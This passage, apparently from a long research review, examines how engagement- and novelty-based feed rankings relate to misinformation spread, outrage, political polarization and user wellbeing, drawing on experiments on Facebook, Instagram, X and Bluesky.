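False rumours were more novel than true ones on all three measures. Replies to false rumours contained more words associated with surprise and disgust, while replies to true rumours contained more words associated with sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The replies are a useful check because they come from readers rather than a topic model, though most people who see a tweet never reply.

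### Is novelty the reason?

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news was more novel than true news and that people were more likely to retweet novel information, but they write that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets". False rumours may also be simpler, more disgusting or more flattering to one side, and any of these traits could explain why people share them.

A later analysis of the Twitter data, *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021), compared true and false chains that had reached the same number of people. A true story and a false one that each reached 100 people had spread in indistinguishable patterns (Stanford University, 2021). The original study had found that false news spread through longer chains and more broadly, but bigger chains are usually longer and broader anyway (Stanford Engineering, *How do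 you beat fake news*). Juul and Ugander don't dispute that false chains are bigger. They conclude that false news is mainly more "infectious", meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on.

A small difference in infectiousness can have a large effect. If each person who shares a story prompts *R* others to share it, on average, and *R* is below 1, then:

average number of sharers = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

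If *R* is 0.5 for a true story and 0.85 (70% higher) for a false one, the true story gets 2 sharers on average and the false one gets 6.7. This can happen without either story taking an unusual route through the network.

However, a story's infectiousness doesn't explain why people share it. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) suggests that false stories may be more unusual or striking, and that people share them for the same social reasons they gossip, often without caring much whether the stories are true. If so, novelty matters because it gives people something to talk about.

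Two other analyses of the same retweet chains cast doubt on surprise as the reason false news spreads more widely. Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, confirmed that false rumours came with more surprise words on average. But words linked to anger, anticipation and trust were associated with a wider spread for false rumours than for true ones, while surprise words were associated with the opposite, though the effect was smaller. This evidence isn't decisive, because the statistical model treats surprise and anticipation as opposites and so can't separate their effects. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) found signs of herding, in which people share a false rumour partly because many others already have. A rumour that spreads this way may become less novel with each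 retweet.

Randomised evidence would be more convincing. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, ideologically surprising posts made people more active, which suggests that surprise can cause engagement. But the software had screened out outrage bait and conspiracy theories, so the trial can't show how much surprise helps a false story. To measure that, researchers would have to show people equally false and equally disgusting stories that differed only in how new they were.

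False rumours in the Twitter data were further in topic from what people had recently read than true ones were. A recommender that sought novelty by ranking these rumours by topic distance would therefore have tended to put false ones above true ones, whatever makes people retweet. A ranking based on retweets would also have favoured false rumours. Both rankings would need a separate check on accuracy.

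In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that average exposure to false news is low and that algorithms aren't largely responsible for it. They find that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe strongly motivated to seek it out. If so, an average across users would be a poor guide to the harm, since a few people might be badly misled even though most would be nearly unaffected.

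### What people learn to post

A ranking also affects what people write. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets. Users who got more likes and shares than usual when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again later. The same news might have prompted both the outrage and the likes, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 people in total. On a simulated social network, participants who were rewarded for outrage learned to choose more outraged posts.

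People also followed the norms of their social networks. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes and shares had less effect on whether someone expressed it. People may therefore keep posting outrage after a platform stops rewarding it if others in their network still do.

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier finding by Brady's team that each moral-emotional word in a tweet on a contentious topic was associated with about 20% more retweets. If the effects multiply, four such words would about double the expected number, a difference large enough for writers to notice.

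In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", a change that applied to nearly all users at once. The stated aim was to improve people's wellbeing by showing them more from friends and family and less that they would watch passively. The company was also worried that people were posting and commenting less. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal described the results in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), using internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. In the new formula a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30.

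Facebook used comments as a proxy for meaningful contact, but people also write long comments when they're furious. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. The estimate is suggestive, but the party had a reason to blame Facebook for its own tone, and there was no similar country without the new ranking to compare with.

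Some of the damage may have been easy to reverse. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, and that its data scientists found people then saw less misinformation and were just as active. Narayanan, who uses the 2018 change as a case study in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, is less hopeful about such repairs and likens them to whac-a-mole.

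Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes ranking as a selection environment in which people who post learn from the messages that rank highly. Over time, this changes the supply of posts for everyone, including people who use a chronological feed. The Bluesky study would have missed most of this effect, because all three feeds drew on posts written for the same network. A three-month experiment could find no change in readers' beliefs even if the ranking were slowly making the whole platform worse.

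Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio reach a similar conclusion in *Ranking for engagement*, using an economic model in which people's behaviour and what the ranking shows them affect each other. In this model, giving more weight to likes or reshares increases misinformation.

Clementson's argument is plausible, but it could also be used to dismiss every experiment that finds no harm. Platforms could test it by changing the ranking at different times in different countries or language communities and tracking what people post. People posted less toxic material when a browser extension hid toxic posts from them, which is some evidence that what people read affects what they write. The Bluesky feeds had no such effect, perhaps because they changed the mix of posts less or because so few participants posted anything toxic to begin with.

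A ranking that rewarded novelty would instead push writers to look for something their readers hadn't seen. Some would do original reporting, but people willing to make things up could publish new stories more often because they wouldn't have to wait for something to happen.

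## Political polarization and opinion

Outrage and false news do more damage if they change people's politics, and experiments on whether feeds do this seem to contradict each other. In 2020, researchers changed the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users and detected no effect on polarization. More recent experiments on X found that a feed can shift political opinions within seven weeks and feelings about the other party within one week. All of these experiments studied engagement rankings or changes to them, not rankings built for novelty or curiosity.

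### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with a team of outside academics on three experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. They published the results in 2023.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed for three months. The sample was about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked and commented less. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook these users saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but almost half as much uncivil content. Their affective polarization, disagreement over issues, knowledge of the election and turnout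 did not change significantly.

The chronological group also spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. So some people replaced one engagement-ranked feed with another, which would make any benefit harder to detect.

The second experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and there was some sign that they knew less about the news. Again, polarization did not detectably change.

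In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced how much content 23,377 people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Its share of what they saw fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight political attitudes changed detectably, and the results ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more on each. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained, perhaps to make up for seeing fewer of them.

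There are several possible reasons for these results. Political posts made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw on Facebook, and people get political information from many other places. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic team, suggest in UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) that a few months may be too short, or that the platforms had already been around too long. Nyhan and colleagues add that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

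### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Meta changed the ordinary Facebook feed during the experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, so readers could easily assume their study compared the chronological feed with Facebook's normal one.

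The emergency measures probably don't reverse the finding about untrustworthy content. That content's share of the feed was 40.9% lower with Facebook's ranking than with the chronological feed. If we undo a 24% fall in the ranked feed's share, it is still about 22% lower. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency measures covered only part of the experiment.

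It's harder to say how the measures affected the polarization results. If Facebook's normal ranking was more divisive than the emergency version, switching away from the normal ranking might have had a benefit that the experiment couldn't detect. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, acknowledges in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that the results apply only to the algorithms of autumn 2020.

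The dispute was also about Meta's openness. Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that the researchers hadn't widely discussed the changes, while Meta said it had been forthcoming. Wagner considered the studies rigorous but thought that Meta's role in setting the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence. More generally, Bagchi and colleagues point out that academics register their plans in advance but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. A company that knew researchers were studying it could temporarily improve its feed.

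### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Facebook experiment with chronological feeds had used the algorithm beforehand, so the experiment could only test the effect of switching it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching X's algorithm on as well as off, without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's engagement feed or its chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, about three-quarters had been using the engagement feed and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

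Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also shifted their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7 percentage points more common among those who switched.

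Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on political views. A small sample doesn't explain this, since about three times as many people started on the engagement feed as on the chronological one. An effect equal and opposite to that of switching the algorithm on would have moved views 0.12 SD in a liberal direction, which the data rule out. Switching the algorithm on or off didn't change affective polarization or which party people identified with.

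Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to whom people followed. X's algorithm showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow. Compared with the chronological feed, more of its posts were conservative or came from political activists, and 58% fewer came from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

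People who have used the algorithm for years have probably already followed the accounts it led them to, and those accounts stay in the feed when the algorithm is turned off. This could also help explain why chronological feeds had no detectable political effect on Facebook.

The explanation is convincing but not proven. The researchers didn't turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people, and they had lists of followed accounts for fewer than half of those who started on the chronological feed. People who chose the chronological feed were also slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the asymmetry, but these people might also differ in traits nobody measured, such as how much they like to be in control.

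If the explanation is right, it would also apply to a recommender built for novelty. Such a system would introduce people to unfamiliar accounts too, perhaps more of them than an engagement ranking does, and its influence could last after someone had turned it off.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how people felt about the other party by reordering their X feeds with a browser extension. They recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension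 reordered feeds only during the last seven.

In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw about 91% fewer. On the 100-degree thermometer, their feelings toward the other party became 2.1 degrees warmer than those of the comparison group. In a parallel experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and feelings became 2.5 degrees colder. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

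People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. Anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 in each case. These effects had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment.

This experiment tested a type of content rather than an engagement objective. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. But political posts got more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement might show people more hostility simply by showing them more politics. The audit by Milli and colleagues found more hostility in the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose.

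Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, thinks the results help reconcile the evidence. He argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that changing how much people see from each side often does little, but changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect.

This fits the like-minded experiment, but the chronological feed on Facebook cut uncivil content by almost half and polarization still didn't fall. The amount of content involved may explain the difference. Uncivil posts were only about 3% of what people in the Facebook experiments normally saw, so halving them changed about 1.5% of the feed. Hostile posts were over 10% of the feeds in the X experiment, and nearly all of them moved out of sight. (Incivility and political hostility aren't the same thing either, since a person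 can swear about football or calmly call for a political opponent's arrest.)

### Rankings that learn from the most active readers

Neither of the X experiments isolated the engagement objective, because a chronological feed differs from an engagement feed in many ways. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) came closer, using a news site the researchers built themselves. The team included Germano and Gómez, who had earlier modelled how ranking for engagement spreads misinformation.

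Each list contained ten articles about a single event, from outlets ranging from the far left to the far right. Participants clicked on one article and could then say that they would like or share it. In the first experiment, 432 people saw the articles in random order. They were somewhat more likely to click on articles near the top and preferred articles that matched their own politics. After clicking, people with the most extreme views said they would like or share the article about half the time, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

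In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each person's behaviour changed the list that later participants saw. One version gave an article one point per click and showed everyone the same list. The other gave 100 extra points for a like or share and made separate lists for left, centre and right, each based only on that group's behaviour.

The extra points give the most extreme readers more influence. Suppose 100 of them click on one article and 50 say they would like or share it. That article gets 5,100 points. If 100 moderates click on another and 35 of them like or share it, it gets 3,600. The first article rises in the list, where moderates on the same side are more likely to click on it too.

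With the second version, people clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Both versions offered the same articles, so the ranking must have caused the difference.

We can't tell how much of the effect came from the reward for engagement, because the researchers introduced it together with personalization. In their simulations, each feature made reading more polarized, and personalization had the stronger effect. The reward was also extreme. A like or share counted 100 times as much as a click, compared with a tenfold gap between replies and likes on X. The experiment measured what people clicked on, so it doesn't show whether their beliefs changed.

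### How large were the effects?

Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, estimates in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that affective polarization in the United States grew by 1.1 standard deviations (SD) over 40 years, or about 0.03 SD a year. This rate makes it possible to compare the experiments that measured attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues equate their two effects with 3 and 3.6 years of change, which is roughly 0.08 and 0.10 SD. The table gives effects in SD, and a positive number for polarization means an increase.

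| Change to the feed | Engagement | Affective polarization | Political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: the three changes in 2020 | Much lower with the chronological feed | Less than 0.03 either way | No detectable change |
| X: algorithm switched on | +0.14 | 0.00 | 0.12 more conservative |
| X: algorithm switched off | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.00 | No detectable change |
| X: hostile posts moved down | No detectable change | −0.08 | Not reported |
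| X: hostile posts added | No detectable change | +0.10 | Not reported |

The results conflict less than headlines make them appear. Switching between an engagement feed and a chronological one had no detectable effect on affective polarization on either company's platforms. The clear effects came from directly changing the amount of hostility in the feed, though their size is uncertain. The plausible range for the effect of moving hostile posts down is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, or about 0.01 to 0.16 SD, which includes the 0.027 SD fall in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

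Switching on X's algorithm affected users' political opinions but had no other political effect. A voter may, for example, come to care more about immigration and still dislike the other party as much as before. A change in opinions isn't in itself a loss of welfare. Whether it's bad for people depends on whether their new opinions are better or worse founded than their old ones, which nobody measured.

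### The ranking objective and everything else

Engagement ranking probably doesn't always move people's views to the right, because it can only promote what people post and it learns from the users who react. On X in 2023, the engagement feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed but only 3% more liberal ones. On a platform where left-wing posts attracted the most replies, the same formula could push people's views to the left.

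The effect of a ranking change also depends on how much political content a platform shows. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political, compared with about 7% of what a typical person saw on Facebook, so a ranking change can affect far more political content on X.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Elon Musk bought Twitter less than a year before the experiment, so his ownership could have strengthened the tilt, but it can't be the whole explanation. To separate the owner's influence from that of the engagement objective, researchers would need to run the same ranking formula under different owners, or different formulas on the same posts.

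If algorithms mainly influence people by changing whom they follow, experiments on long-standing users will underestimate the effect, because past exposure has already shaped whom those users follow. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against this. But few Americans were new to Facebook by 2020, and the experiment didn't track anyone from their first day.

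Deactivation studies also test the explanation based on followed accounts, because people who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow there. When researchers paid Americans to leave Facebook in 2018, political polarization fell, which fits that explanation. But in another deactivation experiment, people who left Facebook became more hostile to other groups.

### Why a whole society may respond differently

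These experiments all compare individuals, while much of the worry about polarization concerns whole countries. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses an electricity grid to explain why effects at the two levels can differ. Suppose researchers randomly choose a few substations and sharply raise the demand on them. The rest of the grid compensates, the lights stay on, and the researchers conclude that high demand doesn't cause blackouts. If they choose many substations instead, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. Because both groups fail, the comparison again shows no difference, and the researchers could draw the same wrong conclusion.

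People on social media are connected in a similar way. Someone with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through an algorithm and shared, and lives under politicians who campaign on the same platforms. These influences, like changes in what people post, reach both groups in an experiment, so comparing the groups won't reveal them.

Removing a cause also may not undo its effects. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine asking people who have long used Duolingo to learn Spanish to stop for a week. They would still speak Spanish, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, someone who has learned over ten years to despise the other party may not unlearn it in three months.

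*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) distinguishes local interventions, which change social media for individuals, from global ones, which change it for everybody. Economists make a similar distinction. One person who gets a degree may earn much more, but if everyone gets one, employers no longer have to pay as much extra for it. The effect on a whole society can be larger than the effect on individuals, but it can also be smaller, as with degrees. If every platform demoted hostile posts, for instance, some of the hostility might move to private group chats.

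Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media on polarization is 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments would measure, because the experiments changed only part of individual users' feeds for a short time, after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. If the true effect in those experiments were as high as 0.03 SD, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or up to about half of the growth in American polarization. This is an upper limit, because the experimental results are also compatible with no effect.

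Other evidence makes a very large effect unlikely. Cunningham notes that American polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, that much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and that other countries haven't seen a similar rise. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan content. Cunningham concludes that social media probably isn't responsible for most of the increase.

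Studies of whole regions are better suited to detecting society-wide effects. Some compare places where internet access or social media arrived at different times, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a fairly consistent pattern of more hate crime, lower trust and more polarization. But those places also differed in other ways, and their residents got a whole platform, including friends, groups and advertisements, so these studies can't show how much of the harm came from ranking by engagement. A platform could measure this by randomly assigning clusters of connected users to different rankings, so that most of each person's friends had the same kind of feed.

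## Wellbeing, boredom and variety

Someone's wellbeing could suffer from using a platform at all, from the objective used to rank its feed, or from a constant supply of new things. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a platform can make people unhappy for reasons other than its ranking, and engagement ranking can be harmful even if novelty isn't. Researchers know the most about the effects of using a platform.

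### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random subset of 2,897 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They became less politically polarized and their subjective wellbeing rose slightly, by about 0.09 SD, but they knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and would accept less money to give it up.

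A much larger experiment in 2020 found a smaller effect. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with Meta, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. Everyone else got $25 to stay off for the first week only, so all participants knew they were in a study of quitting.

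After the election, participants rated how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. On an index of the three answers, people who left Facebook scored 0.060 SD better than the comparison group, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. The Instagram result isn't significant after a correction for the 61 outcomes in the study's plan.

These effects, which are also the subject of Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), are small for one person. They are about as large as if four people in a hundred had gone from feeling happy "sometimes" to feeling happy "often". The average psychological intervention, such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD. Leaving Facebook improved it by about 22% as much, and leaving Instagram by about 15%. (The paper gives these two percentages in the opposite order,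 apparently by mistake.) But people earning $50,000 to $100,000 scored only 0.16 SD higher than people earning less than $50,000, and the Facebook effect is more than a third of that gap.

Leaving the platforms may have helped some groups more than average. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 SD, while the Facebook effect came mostly from people over 35. The Instagram result fits the common worry about young women, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, so the results may not apply to users in general.

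People who left Facebook cut their time on it by 37 minutes a day but their total phone use by only about 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram didn't detectably reduce their total phone use. The Instagram result is therefore mostly a comparison with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube, and provides little evidence about the effects of spending less time on screens.

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, with a weighted average of 0.11. The smallest and largest estimates both came from samples of about 150 people or fewer, so the 2020 figures are probably more reliable.

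### Users who would prefer that nobody had the app

Someone who quits Instagram alone still has friends who make plans on it. To find out how much this matters, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to give it up together. The researchers said they would carry out some of the offers, so the answers had real consequences.

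The table shows the average answers of people who used each platform. The last row follows from the two above it.

| Value of four weeks, per user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Using it while others use it, compared with quitting alone | +$55 | +$47 |
| Using it while others use it, compared with nobody having it | −$24 | −$6 |
| Being without it while others use it, compared with nobody having it | −$79 | −$53 |

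The average TikTok user would have paid $24 for a campus without TikTok but wanted $55 to be the only one to give it up. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for the shutdown. The most common reason these users gave for staying was the fear of missing out (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*).

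In Kleinberg and colleagues' potato chip example, the party guest lacks self-control, whereas a student in a trap of this kind may have thought carefully and concluded, correctly, that being the only one to leave would be worse. Their model also treats the value of staying away as fixed, but in a trap that value falls as more people join, so a platform can gain users without getting any better. Retention is therefore an even weaker sign that people are better off.

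There are several reasons for caution:

- Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study.
- The payments and the survey answers disagree about which platform is worse. When the researchers simply asked users whether they'd prefer a world without the platform, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes.
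- Some students may have been willing to pay because they disapprove of other people's scrolling. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, and students were glad that those exist. But hardly anyone disapproves of map apps, so this doesn't rule the explanation out.
- Students thought the Instagram shutdown had only about a 45% chance of happening. This probably made the result milder, since those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence less.

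The experiment also measured only what students would pay, not how they would feel on a campus without the app. If the students are right about their own interests, though, studies of people who quit alone underestimate the benefit of everyone quitting, because a person who quits alone also misses out on what others are still doing there.

### Is the ranking to blame?

Allcott and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, which estimated that access worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed to rank then, so any harm must have come from something else, perhaps from students comparing themselves with one another. The fear of missing out doesn't depend on a ranking algorithm either, so a purely chronological Instagram could still trap people whose friends use it.

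Changing the ranking and measuring wellbeing would provide more direct evidence. Gauthier and colleagues did this on X, as did Stray and colleagues in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and neither team found a significant effect. But effects of a plausible size would be very hard to detect. If a better ranking improved wellbeing by 0.03 SD, half as much as leaving Facebook did, a trial would need about 17,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for participants' wellbeing at the start. The last survey in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge drew fewer than 4,000 responses.

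That trial also covered only about 8.4 minutes of browsing a day, whereas people who left Facebook gave up 37 minutes a day. If benefits are proportional to time, a ranking that did as much good per minute as leaving Facebook would have raised wellbeing by only about 0.014 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take more than 80,000 people in each group.

Ranking could, however, have a larger effect than leaving the platform, so the deactivation results don't set an upper limit on the effect of ranking. If messages from friends make people happier and the ranking makes them unhappier, the two effects could nearly cancel out in a deactivation study, and a better ranking would then help more than quitting.

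Broad questions are another obstacle. Piccardi and colleagues found a 5-point change in anger while people scrolled X. For someone who scrolls for half an hour a day, that averages about 0.16 points over 16 waking hours, which has almost no chance of showing up in answers to a question about the past few weeks. An effect this brief may also hardly matter to the person's overall mood, unless the anger carries over into the rest of their day. Researchers could check this by messaging people at random times of day, including when they aren't looking at a feed.

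### Switching to escape boredom

People dislike monotony. In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, 142 people chose repeatedly between an option that always produced the same sound or image and one that drew from hundreds. They soon chose the varied option about 80% of the time.

Short-video feeds offer an easy escape from monotony, and people who bore easily may find them hard to put down. *Exploring the relationship between boredom proneness and short-form videos addiction* followed 458 students at a Chinese university and found that those more prone to boredom reported more signs of addiction to short videos six months later. Fear of missing out seemed to explain part of the link. But the study was observational, and this kind of evidence can mislead. When Allcott and colleagues analysed their own experimental data as if there had been no experiment,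 some of the estimates were in the wrong direction.

Tam and Inzlicht, in *Fast-Forward to Boredom* (2024), tested whether switching between videos, or skipping through them, relieves boredom. They first confirmed that people skip more when the videos are boring. They then had students imagine ten minutes with a choice of videos, or with a video they could skip through, and ten minutes with neither option. Students expected to be less bored with the option, and 81% preferred to have it. Other participants then watched videos both with and without the option, in random order, and rated their boredom from 1 to 7.

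| | Participants | Could switch | Couldn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted boredom | 231 students | 3.56 | 4.59 |
| Several short videos or one longer one | 159 students | 3.72 | 3.26 |
| Skipping within a video | 166 students | 3.47 | 3.02 |
| YouTube videos of their own choice | 174 students | 2.74 | 2.49 |
| Several short articles or one longer one | 178 adults | 2.58 | 2.57 |
| Several short videos or one longer one | 175 adults | 2.40 | 2.38 |

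Switching made students more bored, the opposite of what they had expected. In the two experiments where the researchers picked the videos, it also left students less satisfied and made the viewing feel less meaningful. Most people therefore preferred the option that served them slightly worse, which is another reason to be careful about inferring welfare from choices.

The effects were small, however, and disappeared on average in the two older samples. Adults in those samples who had just been free to switch found a single video more boring than those who watched the single video first. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that switching raises people's expectations, so that one video no longer satisfies them, which would be worrying if it happened every day. But in the adults' video experiment, boredom rose by about 0.4 points in the second ten minutes whichever arrangement came first, so people may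 just have been getting tired of the study.

The YouTube experiment also has a flaw. People who had to stay with one video could take as long as they liked to choose it, and took about two minutes on average, whereas people who could switch had to do any searching within their ten minutes. Choosing carefully, rather than staying with one video, may have reduced boredom.

Most of these experiments varied people's freedom to switch between videos or articles that researchers had matched for how boring they were, and none tested novelty itself. A recommender could offer novelty without switching, for example by suggesting an unfamiliar three-hour film that someone watches to the end. But a system that explores will also suggest more things people don't like, and a feed that makes skipping effortless encourages them to keep looking. If switching is harmful, novelty may do more harm in a feed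 of short videos than in a film library.

### Varied days and better moods

Outside the feed, variety seems to go with feeling better. Catherine Hartley and Aaron Heller, psychologists at New York University and the University of Miami, led a study published in 2020 that combined location data with reports of mood. More than 100 people in New York and Miami shared their phones' GPS data for three months and regularly rated how they felt, according to the Association for Psychological Science. For each day, the researchers computed "roaming entropy", which in its basic form is:

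roaming entropy = −sum over places of [share of the day × log₂(share of the day)]

Someone who spends half the day at home and half at the office scores 1 bit. If they spend half the day at home, a quarter at the office and an eighth each in a park and a café, they score 1.75 bits. A varied day scores higher even if all the places are familiar, so the researchers also looked at visits to new places.

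People felt better on days with higher roaming entropy. They also felt better the day after, Hartley says in an interview carried by the Association for Psychological Science, and people in a good mood went on to have more varied days. Variety and mood may therefore affect each other. The order of events is some evidence that variety helps, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to have more varied days, and good news could both cheer people up and get them out of the house.

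Findings about physical variety are also hard to apply to recommender systems. Roaming entropy measures variety in where people go, so someone who watches 200 videos on 200 subjects without leaving the sofa has a roaming entropy of zero. A varied day involves exercise, daylight and other people, any of which could improve someone's mood. Heller suggests in the University of Miami's *Variety may be the spice to pandemic life* (2020) that mental exploration might have similar benefits, but calls this speculative.

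### Interesting experience as part of a good life

All of this treats novelty as good if it improves people's mood and bad if it worsens it. But the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate, whom Tam and Inzlicht cite, argued in 2022 that a *psychologically rich* life, full of varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world, is good in its own right. They distinguish it from a happy life, which is pleasant and contented, and a meaningful life, which has a purpose. A war reporter, for example, might have a rich life with little contentment. Part of their evidence is that some people say they would choose a rich life even at the expense of a happy or meaningful one.

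Whether richness is part of welfare depends on which theory of welfare is right. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, so an interesting experience benefits people only if they enjoy it, then or later. Preference theorists hold that it benefits anyone who wants it after careful thought. Other philosophers think some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, and interesting experience could be one of those things. Oishi and Westgate's evidence about what people would choose fits the preference theory best, but it doesn't refute hedonism, because people may choose a rich life in the hope of enjoying the memories.

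If interesting experience is good for people in itself, a recommender that optimises for it is partly optimising for welfare, even when its recommendations lower their mood. A documentary about a famine may spoil an evening and still make someone's life better, though recommending it would count as a mistake if welfare were judged by mood alone. This argument doesn't extend to engagement, because hardly anyone thinks clicking is good in itself.

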